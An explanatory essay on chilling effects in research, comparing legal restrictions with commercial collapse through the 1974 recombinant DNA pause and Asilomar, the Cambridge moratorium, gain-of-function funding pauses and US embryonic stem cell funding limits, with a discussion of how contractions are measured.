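# How Research Fields Respond to Legal Restriction and to Commercial Failure

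## What counts as a chilling effect, and how is it measured?

A field of research can shrink because a government restricts it, or because the business that helped to pay for it fails. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 out of concern for safety. In 2001 the United States limited public money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. Many countries banned human cloning, and the European Union made it hard to get genetically modified crops approved. Other fields lost their customers. American utilities stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s. Many companies that sold expert systems (programs that used hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement) failed around 1990, and the dot-com crash of 2000 put many internet firms out of business. Comparing these cases requires defining a few terms and estimating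 how much research would have happened without the restriction or business failure.

### The idea of a chill

The phrase "chilling effect" comes from American constitutional law. In *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made state employees swear they had not belonged to any listed "subversive" organisation in the past five years. Members lost their jobs even if they had not known the organisation's purpose. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought such a law harmed more than the people dismissed, because it tended "to chill that free play of the spirit" in teachers generally. In *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), the Court applied the idea to a Louisiana statute, holding that even prosecutions bound to fail had a "chilling effect on protected expression". A defendant could appeal, but as the entry *chilling effect* in MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia explains,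 an appeal does nothing for third parties who keep quiet in the meantime.

A chilling effect in research is a fall in lawful work caused by the threat, cost or uncertainty that a restriction creates. For example, when a law bans one kind of experiment, laboratories that stop doing it are simply complying, but the chilling effect includes any related experiments they drop even though those remain legal.

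A chilling effect is easiest to see where nobody forbade anything in the end, and the sociologist Joanna Kempner found such a case. In July 2003 Congressman Patrick Toomey proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four of the grants concerned sexual behaviour. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers, most of them on sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative lobbying group later said it had drawn up the list. The NIH reviewed every grant on it, defended them all and withdrew no money.

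For *The Chilling Effect* (2008), Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and then, in 2006, sent a survey to all 162 people affected by the controversy, of whom 82 (51%) replied. About half of those said they now left "red flag" words such as "gay", "AIDS" or "needle-exchange" out of the titles and abstracts of their applications. ("I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'", one wrote.) Some also changed the research itself, with 7% reframing their studies to be less sensitive and 17% dropping studies or choosing not to renew them. Four people changed their careers; two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country and one left academic research. Yet all but eight of the 82 had already applied to the NIH again, so the controversy changed what people applied for more often than it stopped them from applying.

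These are memories of events two or three years old, and Kempner is clear that they cannot prove cause. It is also unclear whether the missing half would raise or lower the result. Three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were eager to talk. If none of the 80 who did not respond changed anything, the quarter of respondents who reframed or dropped studies would make up about 12% of the whole group, which is still a lot for a controversy in which nobody lost a grant. The survey also reached only established grant-holders, so it missed any students who saw the controversy and chose another subject.

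### Bans, pauses and lost customers

A ban is a law that forbids an activity, whoever pays for it. German law, for instance, makes it a crime to alter human genes in a way that children inherit. A moratorium is a suspension presented as temporary, whether scientists adopt it themselves or a government imposes it.

Restrictions described as temporary are sometimes meant to last. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan observed that "moratorium" once meant permission for a debtor to pay late. The word suits the pause of the 1970s, when biologists held off from certain experiments while they worked out safety rules. In other cases, he wrote, it means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example is the limit Congress placed on federal money for research on fetuses and embryos. Congress meant the limit to last, and it looked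 temporary only because American budget laws expire.

In a de facto moratorium, officials halt an activity by withholding approvals, though no law forbids it. American rules of the 1970s let the government fund research on in vitro fertilisation only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed it. The board lost its budget in 1980 and no health secretary replaced it, so no proposal could get the required review. (Cook-Deegan thinks "de facto moratorium" is too mild a term and calls it a ban.) Private clinics carried on with patients' fees and donations, so the episode also looks a lot like a funding restriction, a rule that withholds public money from research that stays legal with other money. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that by refusing to fund the work, the government had given up its most direct means of influencing it.

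Commercial failure is the collapse of sales, orders or investment on which a field's research partly depended. The research remains legal, and a university group with a public grant may hardly be affected. Who can carry on therefore depends on the type of shock. A ban stops everyone in the country who obeys it, while a funding restriction leaves people with private money free to continue.

### Contraction, durability, breadth and relocation

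A contraction is a fall in a field's research below the level expected without the shock. A field that was expected to double in ten years but did not grow has contracted by half, even if no laboratory closed. Durability is how long research takes to return to the expected level, and breadth is how far the contraction spreads across countries, institutions and related lines of research. A shallow fall across twenty countries and a total halt in one can remove the same amount of work, so a single figure can't distinguish them.

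Relocation is the movement of people, projects or experiments to another country, state, funder or employer. From inside the country they leave, it looks the same as contraction. Scientists can also stay and switch to a substitute technique, which reaches much the same goal without the restricted step. The restricted line of research then shrinks, but the broader field may not.

None of the usual measures catches all of this.

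| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Open research, by country and year | Work that companies keep to themselves; changes of topic when output stays level |
| Patents | Work that someone hopes to sell | Much basic research; inventions that firms keep secret |
| Field trials (outdoor test plantings of genetically modified crops, which need official permission in the EU) | Research close to the farm, from permit records | Laboratory and greenhouse work; the same trial in another country |
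| Degrees | The supply of new specialists | Anything recent, since students take years to graduate; graduates who go into other work |
| Jobs | Where people earn their living | People who keep the post and change the subject |
| Investment | What backers expect, almost at once | Publicly funded work; in a boom it reflects prices as much as research |

The measures also change at different speeds. Investment can vanish in a month, while the number of degrees awarded changes years later. If a crash is measured by share prices and a law by publications, the crash will look more sudden than it was for researchers.

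Publication counts are the most common measure of a chilling effect, but they can miss it. In February 2025, US agencies began to enforce lists of unwelcome words, including "diversity" and "climate change", in grant applications and other research documents. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 14,412 economics working papers, the drafts that economists circulate before peer review, from 2020 to 2025. They compared authors at American universities that rely heavily on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large federal funder, with authors at American universities that rely on it less. At the more reliant universities, the share of papers whose abstracts used listed words about gender, race or the environment fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to the others. The drop was about as large when they excluded papers that acknowledged NSF money, and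 the government had no control over working papers. When they followed the same authors over time, the estimate shrank to 4.6 points and became less certain, so some of the fall may reflect who was publishing. They found no clear change in the number of papers per author, so a count of papers alone would have missed the drop.

Keyword searches have a related weakness, which Kempner encountered. Once researchers disguise their topics, a search of the grant database can't show whether funding for those topics fell.

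### Estimating what would have happened

Measuring a contraction requires an estimate of how the field would have developed without the shock. Researchers usually base this estimate on a comparison field, a similar field that the shock did not affect. Suppose a country published 100 papers a year in some field before a restriction and 120 after it, while a similar, unrestricted field grew from 100 to 160 over the same years. The restricted field still grew, but it published 40 fewer papers a year than it probably would have without the restriction, a contraction of a quarter. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They subtract the change in the comparison field from the change in the affected field, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally.

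Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, argue that a comparison field must be unaffected by the shock, resemble the restricted field beforehand, and afterwards be a fair guide to what the restricted field would have done without the shock. To estimate how far American stem cell research fell behind, they compared it with research on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Biologists first reported RNA interference in 1998, the same year as human embryonic stem cells, and it provoked no comparable controversy. The shock should also come as a surprise, because scientists who expect a law may leave the field early and distort the "before" period. Few laws meet this condition well, since legislatures tend to debate them in public for months.

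Furman and colleagues tracked each field by counting later papers that cited its founding papers. This method works as long as citation habits stay the same. The counts would be misleading if stem cell scientists had stopped citing the founding papers to avoid attention. The method is also less suited to cases where people leave a line of research entirely.

A simpler measure is the relative share, which is a country's share of the world's papers in the restricted field divided by its share in a comparison field.

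$$\text{relative share} = \frac{\text{country's share of papers in the restricted field}}{\text{country's share of papers in the comparison field}}$$

Dividing a country's share of papers in a restricted field by its share in a comparison field gives its relative share, and a value below 1 suggests a contraction. *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine, 2008) reports that American scientists produced 36% of stem-cell-related papers and 47% of papers related to RNA interference, a relative share of about 0.77. The division removes strengths and weaknesses that a country has in all fields. Japan and France, for example, trailed in both fields, and Levine suspects that the way they organise public science contributed, as well as their stem cell rules.

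Researchers who study publication data have long used a similar measure, the activity index. *Multi-Affiliated Authors Behave Differently across Fields and Host Country Preferences* (2023) defines it as a country's share of publications in one field divided by its share in all fields. To judge the effect of a restriction, it is better to compare the restricted field with one well-matched field than with all fields, because a new and fashionable subject does not grow the way science as a whole does.

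A relative share below 1 can only suggest a chilling effect, because the low share may predate the law. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, identified stem cell papers by keyword instead of by citation. They found that the American relative share was about 0.47 in 1998–2001, mostly before the funding limits of August 2001, and rose afterwards. Even that early value is not a clean baseline, because Congress had barred federal money for destroying embryos since the mid-1990s. It is also based on few papers. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* counts only 42 in the field's first five years, few enough for one busy laboratory to shift a country's share. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, treat how to measure the policy's effect as an open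 dispute, and much of that dispute is about which papers belong to the field.

A more important limitation for comparing laws with crashes is that shares add up to 100%. A country's share can fall merely because others spend more, and a slump that hits every country equally leaves all the shares unchanged. The relative share is suited to studying national laws, but it is close to useless for a worldwide crash, which requires comparing the field's total output over time with another field's.

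### Why laws and crashes are hard to compare

Legal and commercial causes often occur together. A restriction raises costs and deters investors, so a field may lose its legal permission and its market at the same time. People still dispute how much regulation drove up the costs that ended nuclear power construction. Unrelated events can also obscure a restriction's effect. The American stem cell policy came a month before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and during the dot-com bust. A comparison field controls for such events only if they affected both fields about equally.

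Laws and commercial crashes do not affect fields at random. I think this selection is the worse problem, because more data cannot remove it.

Legislators find it easiest to ban what few people want to do. When officials debated inherited changes to human genes in the 1980s, nobody could make them safely and it was hard to think of a patient who needed them, so, as Cook-Deegan recalls, a ban seemed to sacrifice little. He thought much the same of human cloning in 1997. If nobody then does the research for decades, people credit the ban, even though lack of interest alone might have had the same result.

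Estimates of how much a commercial crash reduces research can be biased by the choice of starting point. Crashes tend to hit fields that have recently boomed, because a market has to grow before it can collapse. Measuring from the peak makes the drop look very large, but some of the peak-year work would probably have ended without the crash. The trend from before the boom is a fairer baseline, though researchers have to decide when the boom began, and the size of the measured contraction can depend heavily on that choice.

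A ban that has had almost no effect on research for years can also begin to hinder it when doctors find a reason to try what it forbids. In 1995 researchers proposed a way to spare children from diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes and pass only from mother to child. The method moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg, so a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children. The American committee that reviewed gene therapy had said only that it would not consider inherited changes "at present", and could have changed its policy with an announcement. In Germany the procedure was very likely a crime, and parliament would have had to amend the statute to allow it.

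## What did the 1974 pause do to recombinant DNA research?

No law required the 1974 pause. Biologists asked one another to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources, and ended the pause seven months later by a show of hands. The safety rules that followed stayed strict for about six times as long as the pause and probably delayed more research. They also pushed some experiments elsewhere and helped researchers whose methods needed fewer safety precautions.

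### Gene splicing and why it worried people

The technique depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) isolated one called EcoRI. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, found that it leaves "sticky" ends, which cling to the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A researcher can therefore cut open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome), cut a gene out of another organism, and let the ends join. Bacteria that take up the altered plasmid copy the foreign gene every time they divide.

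Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford did this in 1973 with two bacterial plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. By that October, John Morrow, another Stanford student, had worked with them to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Every colony that grew was a clone, with copies of one piece of frog DNA. The bacteria also transcribed the frog DNA into RNA, the first step towards making a protein, so it seemed possible that bacteria would one day make insulin for diabetics.

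The worry began in 1971, when Mertz's supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His group planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so escaped bacteria might carry the genes of a tumour virus into people. Berg consulted colleagues and put off inserting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

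Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. A meeting in January 1973 reviewed the viruses that laboratories used and found no evidence that any of them had caused cancer in humans. Several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and their cancer rates looked normal. But these facts concerned natural viruses, and nobody had any experience with the new hybrids. As Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, observes, the answers would have to come from the same experiments that people were afraid of. (Fredrickson directed the NIH when it issued its rules and when it relaxed them, so he was a participant as well as a historian.)

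### Seven months without certain experiments

In June 1973 Boyer described his work with Cohen at a conference in New Hampshire, and the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg. He and six others met for a day in April 1974 and wrote a public letter, which they released at a press conference on 18 July.

The letter asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that their strain did not already have. The other was linking DNA from tumour viruses, or from other animal viruses, to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. The signatories also asked colleagues to "carefully weigh" any plan to join animal DNA to a plasmid, but did not ask them to stop. They wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting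 for early 1975.

The pause therefore covered only part of a very young field, and work like Morrow's frog experiment could go on. Some scientists wanted tighter limits. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, argued for them in a 16-page memorandum to hundreds of colleagues, and promised to stop the first type of experiment, which he was already doing. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, was furious, partly because the version in *Nature* omitted a word and seemed to ban research he had done for years. A misprint like that could have a small chilling effect by itself, though Anderson responded by writing to the journal.

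The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists came, some 60 of them from outside the United States, and 16 journalists watched. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), opened the meeting. He told the participants to leave aside military uses of the technique and the genetic engineering of humans, so the discussion was mostly about laboratory safety.

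They disagreed about almost everything else. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted the pause to end without the elaborate precautions that one working group had drafted. The British delegate Sydney Brenner promoted "biological containment", which meant using bacteria, viruses and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might have the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson thinks this frightened the scientists into uniting. The next morning they overwhelmingly backed Brenner's proposal to end the pause and resume work with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the full statement, including Watson and Cohen, who complained that he had not seen the wording.

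Under the agreement, the precautions for each experiment depended on its estimated risk, and a few experiments remained off limits. The day after the meeting closed, an NIH advisory committee adopted the agreement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* notes that people have since invoked Asilomar as a model for handling other technologies, from gene editing to artificial intelligence.

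### A patent application in the middle of the pause

Commercial interest in gene splicing grew during the pause. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025, *Journal of the History of Biology*) traces this interest through the letters of the scientists and Stanford's administrators. A few weeks before Berg's group released its letter in July, the *New York Times* reported the frog experiment and the prospect of bacterial "factories" for medicines. Niels Reimers, of Stanford's licensing office, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen that the university should seek a patent. Cohen and Boyer then signed the Berg group's letter. Stanford filed the application in November 1974, because American law required filing within a year of the first publication.

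The pause concerned experiments, so filing a patent did not break it, but the filing embarrassed the people who had called for the pause. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each co-written one of the key papers, refused to sign away their claims as inventors. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers told a Stanford administrator that the university's biochemists were worried about how it looked for Stanford to seek a patent while its scientists advised everyone else to "go slow". They discussed abandoning the application. Berg feared that publicity would derail the safety talks, and most people working on recombinant DNA did not yet know about the application. When Helling raised the patent with Cohen at Asilomar, Cohen would not discuss it.

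In March 1975 the US patent office provisionally accepted most of the claims to the process. Boyer founded Genentech with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before the NIH published its full guidelines. Restrictions can scare off investors as well as researchers, but the possible market was probably attractive enough to outweigh them. As a private company with no federal grants, Genentech also did not have to obey the NIH.

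### Containment levels and the Cambridge moratorium

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. P1 required little more than ordinary good practice. In a P4 laboratory, researchers changed all their clothes and showered on the way in and out. The guidelines also required biological containment, so a scientist needed both a suitable room and an approved strain of bacteria or virus.

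These requirements could stop research that the rules allowed. At Asilomar, one working group had put "shotgun" experiments, which clone random pieces of an animal's whole genome, in the highest hazard class because the pieces might include a dormant virus. Few universities had laboratories secure enough for such work. A biologist without access to one had to wait, travel or choose another project.

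Harvard tried to solve the problem by building a P3 laboratory, which provoked a political fight. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how several Harvard biologists objected to the plan on safety grounds and a Boston newspaper featured the plan on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a longtime opponent of the university, held public hearings. In the summer of 1976, the city council used its public health powers to impose a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city. It also appointed a review board that included physicians, clerical workers and a former mayor.

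In January 1977 the board recommended letting research continue under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council turned the board's recommendations into an ordinance that banned P4 work. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that he wanted to do research that the NIH allowed and Cambridge did not. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. MIT had a P3 laboratory, but until Harvard finished its own, Harvard's biologists had to look for bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or further away. A count of papers by university would probably not show this relocation, since the researchers still belonged to Harvard.

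Fredrickson records that members of Congress drafted and debated bills to govern the research, and that opponents asked courts to forbid it. Congress never passed a law. Cohen and Watson both lobbied against legislation. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Watson had come to regret his early support for the moratorium. Meanwhile, the evidence about the hazard improved, and in 1977 a meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious danger of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming an epidemic pathogen.

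Even so, Fredrickson dates the first substantial relaxation to the end of 1978, almost four years after Asilomar. NIH then loosened the guidelines further but kept them. In August 2026 it proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The draft, set out in *Request for Comment* (2026), would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money.

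### Three groups and the insulin gene

The race to make insulin in bacteria shows how the rules affected active laboratories, because three groups responded to them in different ways.

The UCSF group went first. In early 1977 its scientists broke the rules by cloning the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi recounts that they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. They published the result that June, so repeating the work delayed them by months at most. News of the breach also did some political damage, because it came out while Congress was considering whether scientists could be trusted to police themselves.

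Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard had also made rat insulin in bacteria, but the human gene required much stricter containment. Cambridge had banned P4 laboratories, and Scheffler reports that Gilbert feared delay under the city's rules. In 1978 he took students and postdoctoral researchers to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, with what he calls "a laboratory in a kit". They worked there for a month and failed. In DNALC's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, an interview on an educational website, Gilbert attributes the trip to the more severe restrictions on work with human insulin. The caption gives a "moratorium" as the reason, but the national pause had ended in 1975 and the Cambridge moratorium had given way to the ordinance in 1977.

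It is hard to know how much the trip contributed to the failure, since experiments also fail in well-equipped laboratories at home. But Gilbert's group had only a month in a borrowed building, while a group working at home can try again the following week.

Genentech's collaborators built the insulin gene chemically, one short stretch of DNA at a time, instead of cutting it from a human chromosome. Human DNA required strict containment, largely because a piece cut from a chromosome might carry an unknown virus. The synthetic gene contained only the sequence its makers had designed, so it needed less protection under the NIH guidelines. The guidelines did not bind Genentech itself, but much of its early work took place in academic laboratories that had to follow them. Chemical synthesis also had scientific advantages, since insulin is a small protein and its gene was short enough to build.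 In 1978 Genentech announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria.

The rules may therefore have affected who first made human insulin more than when it was made. If all three groups had been free to clone the human gene in their own laboratories from 1975, Gilbert or UCSF might have beaten Genentech, perhaps by a year. A much bigger lead seems unlikely, because UCSF did not have even the rat gene until 1977.

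### Did the pause cost years or protect the field?

Critics believe biology lost years of work because of the pause. Defenders of the pause reply that scientists kept control of their research and avoided a federal law by acting first.

The usual ways of measuring a contraction are hard to apply to the 1974 pause. Scientists had been cloning DNA for only about a year when Berg's group released its letter, so there is little earlier trend to project forward. The group addressed the letter to scientists worldwide, which rules out comparison with a country that carried on as before. A comparison with another new laboratory technique might work, but it would have to separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the excitement that made recombinant DNA research grow so quickly. Fredrickson and Yi base their histories on letters, archives and interviews, not counts of projects or papers.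 Their histories can be used to date the restrictions and describe individual delays, but not to calculate a percentage for the field as a whole.

For most of the field, the claim of lost years is too strong. The pause lasted just over seven months and covered two types of experiment. Strict rules then applied until the end of 1978, so a project that needed a P4 laboratory or a tumour virus could have lost more than four years. Other projects lost little. During those four years scientists cloned the rat insulin gene, made human insulin and started companies. Watson thought the moratorium was a mistake, but in 1981 he and the biologist John Tooze described the whole story as a drama that began with calls for a moratorium and ended "almost eight years later in a worldwide boom industry based on DNA", which suggests that the field suffered no lasting harm.

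One solid fact supports the opposite claim, that the pause secured the field's freedom. Congress never passed a law regulating the research, so the NIH could loosen its guidelines when the danger began to look smaller, without asking Congress to amend a statute. The guidelines did not even bind companies without federal grants. A federal law written in 1976 or 1977, when fear was greatest, might well have kept the rules strict for longer.

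But Congress might not have considered a law if scientists had not raised the alarm. Fredrickson, who admired Asilomar, concedes that the scientists endangered the freedom they depended on when they restricted themselves. The alarm also long outlasted the evidence for it. In 1981, a biotechnology company called the Genetics Institute wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. A local politician asked its scientists how his constituents should feel about something that had frightened the experts five years earlier. The company gave up on the site. Berg was reluctant to say whether he regretted speaking out, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

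Scheffler defends the local rules differently, arguing that they helped build the biotechnology industry around Boston because firms knew what to expect. Biogen, which Gilbert had helped found, considered several towns in 1980 and chose Cambridge, although it had the strictest rules in the area. According to an internal document, the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while the towns nearby were still unpredictable. Biogen then discovered that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and it worked with officials to write a new one. Its main demand was that the city not be able to reopen the question every year. The Genetics Institute also ended up in Cambridge, after trying Somerville and then Boston.

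This is good evidence that companies could operate under local rules and disliked uncertainty more than inspections, but weaker evidence that the rules attracted them. Biogen's scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard and MIT, which practically required a Cambridge address whatever the council did. Biotechnology also flourished in California, where Genentech settled in South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville instead of Berkeley for the same reason.

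On balance, the pause itself did little harm, and the containment rules did moderate harm that mostly passed within five years. Self-regulation probably helped keep Congress out, but it was partly protecting scientists from a political reaction that their own letter had started.

### Later pauses on dangerous pathogens

The US government has since paused another kind of biology research by withholding funding. The gain-of-function research that worries regulators alters a virus or other microbe in ways that may make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. In October 2014 the government stopped new funding for experiments expected to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review for the riskiest proposals. The pause lasted more than three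 years, about five times as long as the one in 1974–75, and the scientists affected could not vote to end it.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NIH and other agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy from 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), the agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and all 40 were still on hold in September 2026. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the sudden pandemic that most people worry about with this research. The agencies also suspended some antibody work that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

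A permanent policy followed in July 2026. It bars federal funding for seven categories of experiment, including those that could make a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system. Earlier rules focused on pathogens that might cause a pandemic, but this policy appears to cover all pathogens. Researchers must identify risky projects themselves before applying for funding, and those who break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new life sciences grants for five years. Officials planned to bring the policy into effect in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, but it calls for a group of agencies to consider how to control it.

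The 1974 letter named two types of experiment that a molecular biologist could recognise fairly easily. The 2026 policy has vaguer boundaries and heavier penalties, so a cautious researcher has good reason to avoid lawful experiments near those boundaries. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage all research into infectious disease and believes it is meant to. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, thinks the wording is so unclear that the policy could be too strict or too lax.

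## Did limits on embryonic stem cell research shrink the field or move it?

The American limits on embryonic stem cell research, like the later ones on dangerous pathogens, applied to federal money. From August 2001 to March 2009, scientists could use other funding to study any human embryonic stem cells if their state allowed it. American research fell well behind at first but had caught up, or nearly, by about 2007. Part of it moved to private donors, state programmes and foreign collaborators. People still disagree about how far it fell behind, mostly because they have counted different papers over different years. Countries with stricter laws fell further behind over the decade, although the laws may not be the only reason.

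### The cells and the August 2001 policy

A stem cell can copy itself by dividing and can also produce more specialised cells. Adults have stem cells in many tissues, but these mostly produce the cell types of their own tissue, and some are scarce. Those that make blood are only about one in 10,000 to 15,000 bone marrow cells. Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old. They can turn into any of the body's 200 or so cell types and multiply readily in the laboratory, so biologists hoped to use them to study early development and eventually to treat illnesses such as Parkinson's disease and type 1 diabetes.

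Extracting embryonic stem cells normally destroys the embryo, which is the main reason people object to the research. But a laboratory needs to do this only once to start a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing and can be shared with other laboratories. Many scientists therefore use embryonic stem cells without handling an embryo, and American policy treated deriving a line and using one as separate activities.

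James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cell lines in 1998 with money from the company Geron. He could not use federal money because of a rider that Congress attached to the NIH's budget every year. In August 2000, under President Clinton, the NIH announced that it would fund research that used the cells, including any new lines derived with private money. It invited applications and scheduled a meeting to review them on 25 April 2001. By then George W. Bush was president, and the NIH cancelled the meeting a few days beforehand.

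On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that scientists could spend federal money on existing embryonic stem cell lines but not on any derived later. Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, identifies this cut-off date as the difference from Clinton's guidelines, since neither president offered federal money for deriving lines. The NIH had made no grants under Clinton's guidelines, so Bush narrowed what scientists had been promised but also gave the field its first federal grants. In 2005 the government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research, out of roughly $550 million for all stem cell research.

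Bush said more than 60 stem cell lines would qualify for federal funding. Five years later the NIH had approved only 21, and biologists had grown all of them on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. A scientist with private money could use newer lines, but anyone who also held a federal grant had to do the two kinds of work in separate laboratories. *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research* recounts that Congress twice passed bills to overturn the restrictions and Bush vetoed both.

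### How far American research fell behind

The most detailed estimate of the American shortfall comes from Furman and colleagues. They began with 16 papers on human embryonic stem cells that the NIH had listed in June 2001 as central to the subject, and 51 leading papers on RNA interference for comparison. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they sorted the papers that cited these by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States. They measured the shortfall as the amount by which the United States lagged in stem cell research beyond any lag in RNA interference.

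American output averaged an estimated 35–40% below the expected level after the policy, with most of the shortfall in the first three years. The gap was 51% in 2001, 58% in 2002 and 60% in 2003, then shrank to between 26% and 34% in 2004–2006 and to 21% in 2007.

By 2007 the shortfall was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error for that year runs from a shortfall of almost half to a surplus of a fifth, so this is weak evidence of a full recovery.

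At the 25 highest-ranked American universities, the shortfall averaged about 33%, and output recovered almost completely after 2003. At other American institutions, the shortfall averaged 46%, and output had only partly recovered by 2007. Rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Its scientists kept their embryonic stem cell work physically separate from anything that used federal money, which a poorer university would have struggled to afford.

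Foreign partners also helped American researchers, who could leave the restricted part of a project to a colleague in Britain or Israel and do the rest at home. Papers by Americans alone fell furthest, while those written with colleagues abroad dipped in 2001 and then kept pace.

The figure for 2001 is hard to interpret. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach print, so a policy announced in August can hardly have caused a shortfall in that year's papers. They suggest that uncertainty after the 2000 election deterred scientists, who didn't know whether the NIH would keep Clinton's guidelines. That would be a chilling effect in the strict sense, because no rule had yet changed. But by the same estimate, scientists must have begun much of the work published in early 2001 before the election. The estimates also show an American shortfall of 36% in 1999,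 when there was no new policy to explain it, but only 11% in 2000. The early figures are based on few papers and fluctuate, so part of the drop in 2001 may be noise.

The choice of comparison field makes a bigger difference. Furman and colleagues repeated the calculation twice, once using papers printed next to the core stem cell papers in the same journals as the comparison, and once using stem cell research on adult or animal cells.

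| Comparison field | 2001 | 2002–03 | 2004–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
| Other stem cell research | −28% (could be chance) | −36% | +5% (could be chance) |

They trust the last comparison least, because a scientist who could not get money for human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse or adult cells. But switching would have raised American output in the comparison field and made the shortfall look larger, and this comparison shows a smaller one. The controversy may have put Americans off stem cells in general. Or the comparison with RNA interference may exaggerate the damage, because Americans were unusually strong in that field, having written about three-quarters of its core papers but only a third of those on human embryonic stem cells. All three comparisons show a clear shortfall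 in 2002 and 2003, of between a third and three-fifths.

Some of the missing research may have moved abroad. The same calculations also estimate how the field did everywhere, before any extra American lag. For 2002–03, the estimate is 7% above the level expected from RNA interference, but the margin of error runs from about 40% below that level to double it, so other countries may have made up for all of the lost American work or none of it.

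### Why a later count found no lasting effect

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Keyvan Vakili and colleagues reached the more reassuring conclusion that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells in a large database of journals. Scientists in the United States accounted for 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research.

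Much of the disagreement comes from the period studied. Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall in the field's first five years, which account for only 42 of the 1,847 papers counted for 1999–2010. If Americans would normally have written a third of those 42 and had written none, their share for the whole period would have dropped by less than one percentage point. A total for 1999–2010 would therefore barely show a slump that ended in 2003. Vakili and colleagues do mention that American output lagged at first.

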